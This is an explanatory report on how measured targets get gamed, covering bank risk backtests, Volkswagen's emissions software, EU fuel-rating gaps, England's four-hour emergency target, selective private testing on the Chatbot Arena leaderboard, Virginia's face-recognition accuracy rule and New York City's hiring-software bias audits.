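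Banks have also overstated their risk. Each quarter has about 63 trading days, so a correct model should produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter. From 2002 to 2006, the banks in Begley and colleagues' data averaged 0.09. Over those five years, a typical bank would have had about two breaches instead of 12 or 13, so it probably held more capital against its trading than the formula would have required with an accurate model. An earlier study of six large American banks found similar caution between 1998 and 2000. Calm markets may explain part of this, since models that use several years of past prices react slowly when volatility falls. Begley and colleagues suggest that banks also wanted to stay well clear of the yellow zone.

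The backtest doesn't penalize banks for overstating risk, so a bank with no breaches gets the same green result as a bank with two or three. That makes sense for a supervisor worried about bank failures, but a green result doesn't establish that the stated losses are calibrated. A long-run average doesn't establish it either. The banks averaged 1.52 breaches a quarter in the crisis years of 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. Over the whole period they averaged 0.54, close to the 0.63 expected from a correct model, even though they had understated their risk in the crisis and overstated it in the calm years.

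## Vehicle emissions tests and hospital waiting targets

Banks reported lower risks when higher ones would have raised their capital requirements. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about the British government's attempt to control inflation through the money supply. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, explain that people change their behavior once they know that someone will use the data they produce to control them.

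A measure can lose accuracy and still push people in the right direction, so the slogan is too sweeping. Most of the reported improvement in European cars' fuel use after 2007 did not happen on the road. Hospitals also did plenty to game England's limit on emergency waits, but the limit seems to have saved lives.

### Volkswagen's test-recognition software

In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers and a driver follows a fixed series of speeds while instruments analyze the exhaust. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognize this routine. The software checked the speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when the car is on rollers. When the signals matched a test, the car fully applied its controls on nitrogen oxides, which damage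 the lungs. On the road it reduced those controls and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of these gases.

The laboratory's measurements were accurate, so repeating the test more carefully would not have exposed the software. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by using portable instruments to measure emissions from cars on ordinary roads.

Europe has since added an on-road test for nitrogen oxides, which became mandatory for most new cars in September 2019. Real traffic has no fixed pattern of speeds, so software can't easily recognize the test. But the official figures for fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2) still come from laboratory tests.

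### The gap between laboratory and road

Burning a liter of fuel releases a nearly fixed amount of CO2, so fuel use and CO2 emissions are effectively the same measurement. The EU announced its first binding limit on cars' CO2 emissions in 2007, passed it in 2009 and phased it in between 2012 and 2015. By 2015, new cars had to average no more than 130 grams per kilometer. Several countries also began to tax cars according to their official CO2 rating.

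Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared official ratings with fuel records that drivers had entered on a German website. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 Dutch drivers, most of them in company cars. The gap is the amount by which road emissions or fuel use exceeded the official figure:

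| Year | Official CO2 (g/km) | Estimated road CO2 (g/km) | Gap, all new cars (Tietge and colleagues) | Gap, newly released versions (Reynaert and Sallee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% | 14% |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% | 13% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% | 14% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% | 15% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% | 16% |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% | 22% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% | 19% |
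| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% | 21% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% | 30% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% | 34% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% | 35% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% | 47% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% | 53% |
| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% | 54% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% | – |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% | – |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% | – |

By official test figures, the industry met the 2015 limit two years early. From 2007 to 2015, average emissions fell by 25% in official tests and by an estimated 9% on the road. The gap between official and road figures is larger in the Dutch data, partly because it tends to jump when a maker redesigns a model. Company-car drivers also tend to drive faster and have less reason to save fuel.

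The upward trend remained when Reynaert and Sallee compared older and newer versions of the same model in the same month to check whether changes in driving explained it. By 2014 the increase was between 34 and 46 percentage points, depending on the method. All ten brands they examined separately showed a large rise. They estimate that about 65% of the rated improvement since the policy began was false.

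Carmakers could do most of this without secret software. They paid the test facilities, and no rule expressly stopped them from modifying the test car. Reynaert and Sallee describe makers removing side mirrors and optional equipment, taping over seams in the bodywork and overinflating the tires. Makers also submitted their own figures for air and rolling resistance, which the laboratory used to set the rollers. Independent testers measured higher resistance, and Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that these figures account for more than a third of the gap. Some of the gap had innocent causes, such as drivers using air conditioning, which is off during the test.

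### Who gained and who lost

Reynaert and Sallee simulated the Dutch car market under a rule that cut average rated fuel use by 5%. In their main case, honest makers complied by shifting sales toward efficient models, which left buyers with cars they liked less. Makers who gamed the test avoided this shift and passed some of the saving on to buyers in lower prices.

Buyers who believed the false ratings still gained about €215 per household compared with honest compliance. Lower prices were worth €232 to them, and choosing the wrong car cost them €17. But average fuel consumption was 6.3% higher and total car sales rose by 4.6%, so environmental damage increased. With no rule in force, the same gaming cost buyers €24, because makers charged more for cars that only seemed efficient.

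This result depends on how makers would otherwise have complied. If they could have improved fuel economy cheaply, gaming cost buyers €375, because buyers missed savings worth more than the price of the technology. Gaming beyond about 9% also left buyers worse off under the 5% rule. Actual gaming was far greater and the actual rule was stricter, so the simulation shows that buyers can gain from a deception but doesn't establish how much they gained.

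The losses are clearer for everyone other than car buyers. Reynaert and Sallee value the emissions cuts that didn't happen at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014. Tietge and colleagues cite an estimate that 11 governments lost about €10 billion in vehicle taxes in 2016. Honest carmakers also lost, because rivals could meet the limit more cheaply.

### A new test and a meter in every car

Europe began replacing its laboratory test in 2017. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) found that the average gap between official and real-world CO2 values for cars registered in 2018 was 30% under the old test and 8% under the new one. The better test removed most of the gap at once, but the gap had grown to 12% by 2023.

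New cars since 2021 also carry a meter that records fuel use and distance. Data from nearly eight million cars show that, excluding plug-in hybrids, real emissions exceeded official ones by 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. These gaps are larger than in the German drivers' records, probably because the data include more company cars. For plug-in hybrids the gap was 265% in 2021 and 401% in 2023, when real emissions were five times the official figure. The test assumes that people drive these cars on electricity far more than they do, so a maker can lower its official average by selling more of them.

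Road data have revealed the problem, but they don't yet count toward a maker's compliance. The European Commission has until December 31, 2026, to publish a method for adjusting makers' official averages from 2030, according to the European Environment Agency. Díaz and colleagues think the adjustment could start in 2027.

### England's four-hour limit

From 2001 the British government published a rating of zero to three stars for each of the health service trusts that run England's hospitals and ambulances. Managers could lose their jobs over a bad rating. One of the main targets concerned the share of patients who spent no more than four hours in the emergency department before leaving for home, a ward or another hospital.

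According to official figures, the share of patients who stayed in emergency departments longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even as attendance rose. But Bevan and Hood cite a study in which departures peaked at the four-hour mark, a pattern that medical need alone would not explain.

They also record that hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. A related target required hospitals to move emergency patients from trolleys to beds within 12 hours, and some met it by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

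Other waiting targets led to worse abuses. Ambulance crews had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. At one hospital, managers met a target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

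Patient surveys suggest that the official figures exaggerated a real improvement. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96%. Patients may misremember, but unlike hospitals, they had no star rating to protect. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the progress was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data.

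### Did the target save lives?

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the spike to measure the target's effect. Their method, called bunching, uses waits well away from four hours to estimate how many patients would have left at each moment without the limit. Suppose the estimate is 100 departures in every ten-minute interval. If the records show 250 in the last interval before four hours and 50 in each of the next three, the limit brought forward about 150 departures. Researchers can then test whether patients with waits around four hours fared better or worse than outcomes at other waits would predict.

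By this method, the target shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, perhaps partly because admission ended the measured wait. Mortality fell by 14%.

Either the shorter waits or the extra care could explain the fall in deaths. Gruber and colleagues compared patients of differing severity and hospitals at different levels of crowding. Deaths fell most where waits fell most, but not where admissions rose most. In a summary on VoxEU, they call this strong evidence that waiting times matter, but not proof of cause. Later data also link longer waits to more deaths. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports a study of more than five million English patients that found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival.

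Bunching analysis compares patients on either side of the limit, so it can't measure harm to people elsewhere, such as those whose operations the hospital canceled or who waited for an ambulance stuck outside. A hospital could create a spike just before four hours by rewriting departure times, but that wouldn't keep patients alive, so at least some of the activity at that point was useful medical work.

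### A public ranking of chatbots

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into a score for each model. Developers advertise high rankings, although they don't have to reach a set score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4. Suppose all 27 were equally good, and chance gave each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, and its 95% confidence interval would lie entirely above the true score about half the time. Publishing the interval therefore wouldn't correct the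 error unless readers also knew about the other 26 attempts. The site could correct it by collecting new votes on the chosen version and discarding the old ones.

Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared less than a third. When they trained a model on increasing amounts of this data, its success rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. They disclose this and report that they submitted private versions themselves to measure the advantage.

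They asked the site to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. In the example above, that limit would reduce the average exaggeration to about 8 points, and publishing every score would let readers correct for the rest.

The operators disputed much of the study. They said their policy on unreleased models was public, any developer could submit more models, and scores for models nobody else could try would be of little use. But they agreed to revise how the site chooses which models to show. Earlier that spring, they had also promised stricter policies after Meta reached a high rank with a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released.

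### Four kinds of gaming

The tactics fall into four groups, and three of them would also work against a disclosure rule:

| Kind of gaming | Examples | Would it work against a disclosure rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the test | Volkswagen's software, taped seams, extra hospital staff while officials were measuring | Yes, because the published figure comes from the same test |
| Choosing the cases | Patients held in ambulances, the best of 27 chatbots, a favorable mix of oximeter volunteers | Yes, unless the rule also requires disclosure of every attempt and every excluded case |
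| Acting only near the line | Departures just before four hours | Mostly not, because there is no line |
| Misreporting | Rewritten ambulance times, makers' resistance figures, banks' low default estimates | Yes, unless auditors check the underlying records |

Replacing a target with disclosure mainly removes the incentive to act on cases near the threshold, and in England's emergency departments that incentive did some good. Without the four-hour target, a hospital that only had to publish its average wait would have had less reason to hurry a patient who had been there for three and a half hours. But the target also led hospitals to neglect patients far from the threshold, including those who had already waited five hours and could no longer count toward it.

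The European fuel rating allows a rare comparison between disclosure and a required threshold, because the same laboratory figure was used for both. For roughly a decade before the CO2 limit, the rating was mainly information for buyers, and the gap between it and fuel use on the road was small and fairly stable. The gap grew rapidly once the limit and the new taxes depended on the rating. This supports disclosure, but firms also had reason to game measures with no pass mark, such as a tax that rises with each gram, a bank's capital formula or a chatbot ranking, because a better number was worth money. A disclosure rule will probably lead to less gaming than a threshold only while less depends on the disclosed figure.

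Bevan and Hood would keep targets but make the checking less predictable. They propose proper audits of the data, in-person visits and some randomness in what inspectors measure and when. They use speed cameras as a model, because drivers may know where a camera is but not whether it is switched on or exactly what speed will trigger it.

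## Virginia's 98 percent rule for police face recognition

When Virginia's legislators set an accuracy threshold for police face recognition in 2022, they relied on tests that a federal agency was already running, whereas European carmakers paid for the tests they had to pass. The agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures face recognition software from companies around the world and publishes the results. Virginia also put the required figure in the statute itself, which few AI laws do.

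Police mostly use face recognition to identify a person in a photograph, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. The software searches a database, often of mugshots, for the most similar faces, called candidates. An officer then decides whether any of them is worth investigating.

### The clause and its expiry

The rule appeared in parallel sections for state, local and campus police. The campus version, Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, required algorithms to have "an accuracy score of at least 98 percent true positives" on "one or more datasets relevant to the application" in a report from NIST's vendor test. It also required "minimal performance variations across demographics associated with race, skin tone, ethnicity, or gender" but set no numerical limit on those variations.

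A true positive is a correct link between two photographs of the same person, so the 98% is a required sensitivity. The FDA also set a specificity threshold for IDx-DR, but Virginia's law had none. Descriptions of the rule often made it sound stronger than it was. VPM News told viewers that the software needed a 98% accuracy rate. The *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for police and prosecutors from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, describes the requirement as 98% "across all demographic groups".

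The legislature never changed the 98 percent figure, but the act expired on July 1, 2026. This brought back a 2021 text that forbids campus police to buy or deploy face recognition unless a statute expressly allows it. Local police had a matching section in the 2021 law. That law did not cover the State Police, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*, so nothing replaced their section when the act expired.

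### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST runs two kinds of test, which it explains in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). In a one-to-one test, the software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score, as a passport gate does when it compares a traveler's face with the passport photograph. If the score reaches a chosen match setting, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false negative occurs when the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive occurs when it matches photographs of two different people.

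In a one-to-many test, the software searches a whole database, which is what police usually need. This is harder because the software has to give a low score to everyone except the right person, or to everyone if that person isn't in the database.

A lower match setting finds more of the right people and also returns more of the wrong ones. Suppose a police force runs 10,000 searches, 40% of them for people who are not in the database. The rates in this table are invented, but the pattern is general:

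| Match setting | Right person found, out of 6,000 in the database | Wrong person suggested, out of 4,000 not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5,700 (95%) | 4 (0.1%) |
| Medium | 5,880 (98%) | 40 (1%) |
| Loose | 5,940 (99%) | 400 (10%) |
| None (the closest face always comes back) | 5,970 (99.5%) | 4,000 (100%) |

At the medium setting, the software meets the 98% threshold and wrongly suggests 40 people, but those errors don't affect its score. Only the strict setting fails to meet the threshold, even though it wrongly suggests the fewest people.

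An officer can't use the similarity score to tell likely matches from unlikely ones without knowing more about the product. Each developer uses its own scale, which may change from one version to the next. NIST also warns that the scores are not probabilities, so a score of 95 out of 100 does not mean a 95% chance that the two photographs show the same person.

### How Virginia applied the figure

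The statute required 98% on only one dataset, a weakness that *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* pointed out. The state's purchasing office set a stricter standard in the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), which accepts an algorithm that reached 98% on at least five of NIST's one-to-one datasets or on three of its one-to-many datasets.

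The directive labels the one-to-many results "R=1, T=0", which is the last row of the table. In NIST's notation, R is the number of candidates examined and T is the match setting, where zero means an investigation. The software is scored correct when its top candidate is the right person, and it can't report that nobody matches. NIST considers this a fair test for police investigations because human reviewers judge the candidates. In the example, reviewers would have to reject about 4,000 wrong top candidates out of 10,000, and neither the statute nor the directive set a standard for how well they did so.

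The one-to-one results are harder to inflate, because NIST fixes the rate of false matches, by default at one in a million, while counting misses. But a search involves many comparisons. At that rate, and assuming the comparisons are independent, a search for someone who isn't in the database has about a 1% chance of producing a false candidate if the database holds 10,000 people, and a 63% chance if it holds a million. The real figures are probably lower, since NIST's pairs should be of similar age, sex and ethnicity, and most people in a database differ more than that. Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report* (2024), which covers 2022, cites NIST's one-to-one test as the force's quality check, although the force's system was for searching mugshots.

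The requirement of "minimal" variation between groups was the only part of the law that could realistically have limited false positives, and the directive repeats the phrase without defining it. A system normally applies one match setting to everybody, and false positive rates at that setting can differ greatly between groups. With one algorithm in NIST's slides, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database returned a false candidate about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. The rate for West African women was about 19 times as high as for Eastern European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

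These ratios partly reflect the size of each group in the database, which had 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false candidates come from the searched person's own group, adjusting for group size changes the ratios to about 60 and 50. On that assumption, the algorithm was about as bad at telling West African women from one another as it was with East Asian women, although the unadjusted ratios differ about tenfold.

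Image quality also affects accuracy. The photographs that NIST used for these searches resembled visa pictures, with good lighting, a uniform pose and no glasses. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) describes NIST's tests on worse images, including webcam pictures and frames from surveillance video. By 2020 NIST was reporting that error rates remained significant with poor photographs or strict match settings, according to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRVT Quality Assessment report seeks to improve face biometrics performance*. Virginia's directive counts datasets but doesn't specify which are relevant to a blurred frame from a shop camera.

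### Recent results and the case for the number

Many products now exceed 98% accuracy on good photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in March 2026 results, Iris ID's algorithm missed 1.08% of matches between border photographs. That would meet the 98% standard, though the algorithm ranked only 112th of more than 350.

For searches, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC's software missed 0.15% of people who were in the database, while returning a false candidate in one of every 1,000 searches for people who were not in it. At those rates, the 10,000 searches in the example would produce nine misses and four false candidates. NIST publishes both figures, so Virginia could have set a limit on each without paying for new tests. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced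 in August that it had come first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one of a database of 12 million people, but its press release gives no error rates.

A threshold like Virginia's has advantages. The purchasing office could check it against public results, without a laboratory, and a vendor could know in advance whether it would pass. The rule also excluded products that NIST had never tested, which may have mattered more than the 98%. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) notes that no other state had required NIST testing, and links the figure to legislators' growing interest in a minimum standard. The association represents the industry, but the point is sound. The rule met Coglianese and Lazer's condition that measurement be cheap, because NIST had already run the tests.

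The threshold ensured accuracy only to the extent that the tested algorithm matched the one in use. NIST tests prototypes, and Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification, palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST* reports that the institute is preparing a study of how they differ from deployed products. The State Police disclosed that their algorithms updated automatically during routine maintenance. The directive told police departments to confirm with the vendor that they had the approved version, so the check depended on what the vendor told them.

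### What Virginia's police disclosed

The 2022 law also required each department that used face recognition to publish a report by April 1 every year. The report had to give the number of searches, the number that produced candidates, the leads examiners offered and the cases those leads closed. It also had to cover the demographics of the people in the searched photographs, the algorithm, and any outside tests of it. Departments did not have to count the leads that pointed to the wrong person, and they could withhold information that might compromise an investigation.

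The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024. The agency then surveyed the departments, and three of the 154 that gave usable answers said they had used the technology. Two had withheld their data because of ongoing investigations, and the third had not known it had to report. The legislature had asked for recommendations on accuracy across demographic groups, but the agency made none because it had no data.

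Most departments had never considered using face recognition. When asked why, they mentioned a lack of money 67 times and a lack of staff 37 times, and 57 said they had never thought about it. They mentioned difficulty with the state's policy or reporting requirements eight times. One department said it could get access through partner agencies if it needed to.

Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists zero searches. The force had dropped its software in March 2024 and not replaced it. Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight* reports that Bristol police started a program in June 2025 under a 27-page directive. With so little reported use, nobody can tell whether the 98% threshold protected anyone in Virginia.

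### Arrests that began with a candidate

The best-known mistake happened in Michigan in January 2020, when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for a watch theft he had nothing to do with. They held him for about 30 hours. The Michigan State Police had searched with a blurred frame from the shop's security video, and the search returned an old driver's license photograph of Williams. Detroit police then put his picture in a lineup of six photographs, and a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft picked him out. The search software came from DataWorks Plus, which also supplied the Virginia State Police until 2024.

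In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, and he spent nearly a week in jail. A Louisiana sheriff's office had used software from Clearview AI, but the arrest warrant application attributed the identification only to a "credible source". Virginia's 2025 list of approved algorithms includes one from Clearview AI.

By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a face recognition search. The count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches American police run or how many mistakes were never discovered. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said in 2020 that the software, used by itself, would misidentify people about 96% of the time. His figure was a rough guess, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with a NIST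 score above 98%, because Detroit's detectives often had poor pictures and some of the people in them may not have been in the database.

### Limits on use and duties to disclose

Virginia had a rule aimed more directly at such arrests. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* barred police from citing a match to establish probable cause in an affidavit, the sworn statement supporting a warrant request. Defendants could still use a match as evidence of innocence. The law also listed 14 permitted uses, banned real-time tracking of identified people in public, and made it a crime for an operator to search for any other purpose. Alison Powers, policy director of the agency that oversees Virginia's public defenders, told VPM News that these restrictions were still too broad.

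The ban on citing a match would not have prevented an arrest like Williams's, because a detective could have cited the witness's choice from the lineup instead. That choice is weak evidence after a face search, because the software has selected someone who looks like the thief and a witness may well pick that person even if he is innocent. Keeping the match out of the affidavit could also have made matters worse, since the judge might not have learned that the lineup followed a face search.

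Detroit's settlement with Williams in June 2024 dealt with this problem. The city's police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a lineup that directly follows one. Before they put a candidate in a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. The settlement sets no accuracy figure, and its main safeguard would work even with bad software if officers follow it. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

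In June 2023, a New Jersey appeals court required disclosure in *State v. Arteaga*. New York police had run a face recognition search on behalf of detectives investigating a New Jersey robbery, and witnesses then picked Francisco Arteaga from a set of photographs. The court ordered prosecutors to give the defense information about the software, its error rates and how the analyst had run the search. This lets a defendant challenge the particular search, including the quality of the photograph, which a NIST score can't establish. But it helps only after prosecutors have brought charges and if the defense knows that a search took place. A defendant in Reid's position, facing an unnamed "credible source", might not know to ask about a search.

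Virginia's 2022 law required police to keep enough records of their searches for courts to order such disclosure. For the State Police, that duty expired along with the 98% threshold and the ban on citing matches in affidavits.

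## New York City's published audits of hiring software

Virginia's law told police how accurate their software had to be, and the state learned almost nothing about how they used it. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen job applicants with software to have an outsider test it for bias every year and to publish the results, but sets no result that the software must reach. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) write in *Null Compliance* that the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

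### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. It applies only when the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment.

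An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor once a year and post a summary of the latest audit on its website. It must also tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, what the tool assesses, and that they may ask for a different process. The department's rules do not require the employer to grant that request. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 per violation per day.

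### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest share for any group to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 28/40, or 0.70. Auditors repeat the calculation for race and ethnicity and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of discrimination. Under Local Law 144, an employer may publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. A woman the tool rejected could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, and the published ratio might help her case.

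The ratio measures neither accuracy nor uncertainty. An employer that picked applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1, so a good score doesn't show that the software can recognize a good worker. The law doesn't require a confidence interval, although one would often be informative. The interval around a ratio of 0.70 runs from about 0.66 to 0.74 with 5,000 men and 5,000 women, but from 0.40 to 1.22 with 50 of each, which is compatible with severe bias against women and with some bias against men.

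Many tools give applicants a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. The rules require audits of these tools to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the top half contains 540 men and 460 women. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.85. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the top 100 applicants will be about 60 men and 40 women, a ratio of 0.67. An employer that interviews only those 100 people would still publish 0.85.

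An average over several jobs can hide even more. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of tools that pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. The rules do not require separate figures for each job, and this invented example shows what can happen without them:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
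|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 160 of 800 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Customer service | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 1.08 |

The tool favors men in each job, but women are selected at a higher rate overall because they mostly apply for the job with the higher selection rate. The published audit would show a ratio of 0.92 for men and 1 for women.

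### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Soon after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

Some of the other 373 employers may not have used such software. Others may have used it but given more weight to a manager's opinion, in which case they had nothing to publish. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises that such employers can properly say the law does not cover them. The rest were breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which employers are which, because each employer decides whether its own tool is covered and doesn't have to report or explain the decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit isn't evidence of either compliance or a breach.

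While the department was still writing its rules, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* warned that the definition would not protect most of the job seekers whom algorithms score.

Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.80. The researchers suspected that employers with bad results were withholding them, so the high ratios may not mean that hiring software is mostly fair. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes their reasoning that lawyers may consider non-compliance "less risky" than publishing evidence that an applicant could use in court. If the city noticed a violation, a year of daily fines for it would come to about $546,000 at most.

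Selective publication can make audit results look much better overall than they are. Suppose 100 employers use covered tools and half of them have ratios below 0.80. If every employer with a good result publishes it, but only one in ten with a bad result does, the public sees 55 audits, 91% of them favorable.

A later search found more audits but the same pattern. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit report they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies, had a public report.

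The law also affected some employers that published no audits. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers that gave up their tools because of the law, even though the city was barely enforcing it. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly the people who replaced the software judged them, and nobody had to audit those judgments.

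### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system ineffective.

The department relied mainly on complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that it received two in two years. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline with 12 calls about hiring software, and only three reached the right place. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. A better hotline would solve only part of the problem, because an applicant who never receives a notice has no way of knowing that software rejected her, and so the worst violations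 are the least likely to produce a complaint.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the independence of the auditors, and how the companies had posted the results. Although these were only potential violations and several may have involved the same company, the gap suggests that the department did not know what to look for. It had made little use of its own investigation workbook or of the experts in the city's technology office.

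Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union compiled lists of employers that had published an audit. All 32 companies came from those lists, so neither review could have caught an employer that had not published an audit.

Six months earlier, the department's commissioner had told the City Council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and favored an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The hotline test makes the small number of complaints poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

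### What has changed since

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells advice on such audits. The department promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, closer work with the technology office and checks that employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources.

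The department's resources have since grown. In May, Levine (2026) reported in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* an authorized staff of 561, the highest in the agency's history, although only 409 of those posts were filled. The new commissioner listed many actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, employment agencies and others, but none about hiring software. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws. In a November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

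New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The Council is also considering a much broader requirement that AI systems sold in the city pass outside validation, part of a package of bills from September described in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026). The word "pass" implies a standard, which Local Law 144 never had.

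### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that rules requiring disclosure seldom help the people they are meant for. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, firms have to present it usefully, and readers have to notice it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. The rule fails if any of these steps fails. Each disclosure also competes for attention with all the others a person receives. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep passing such rules because they cost the government little and offend almost nobody.

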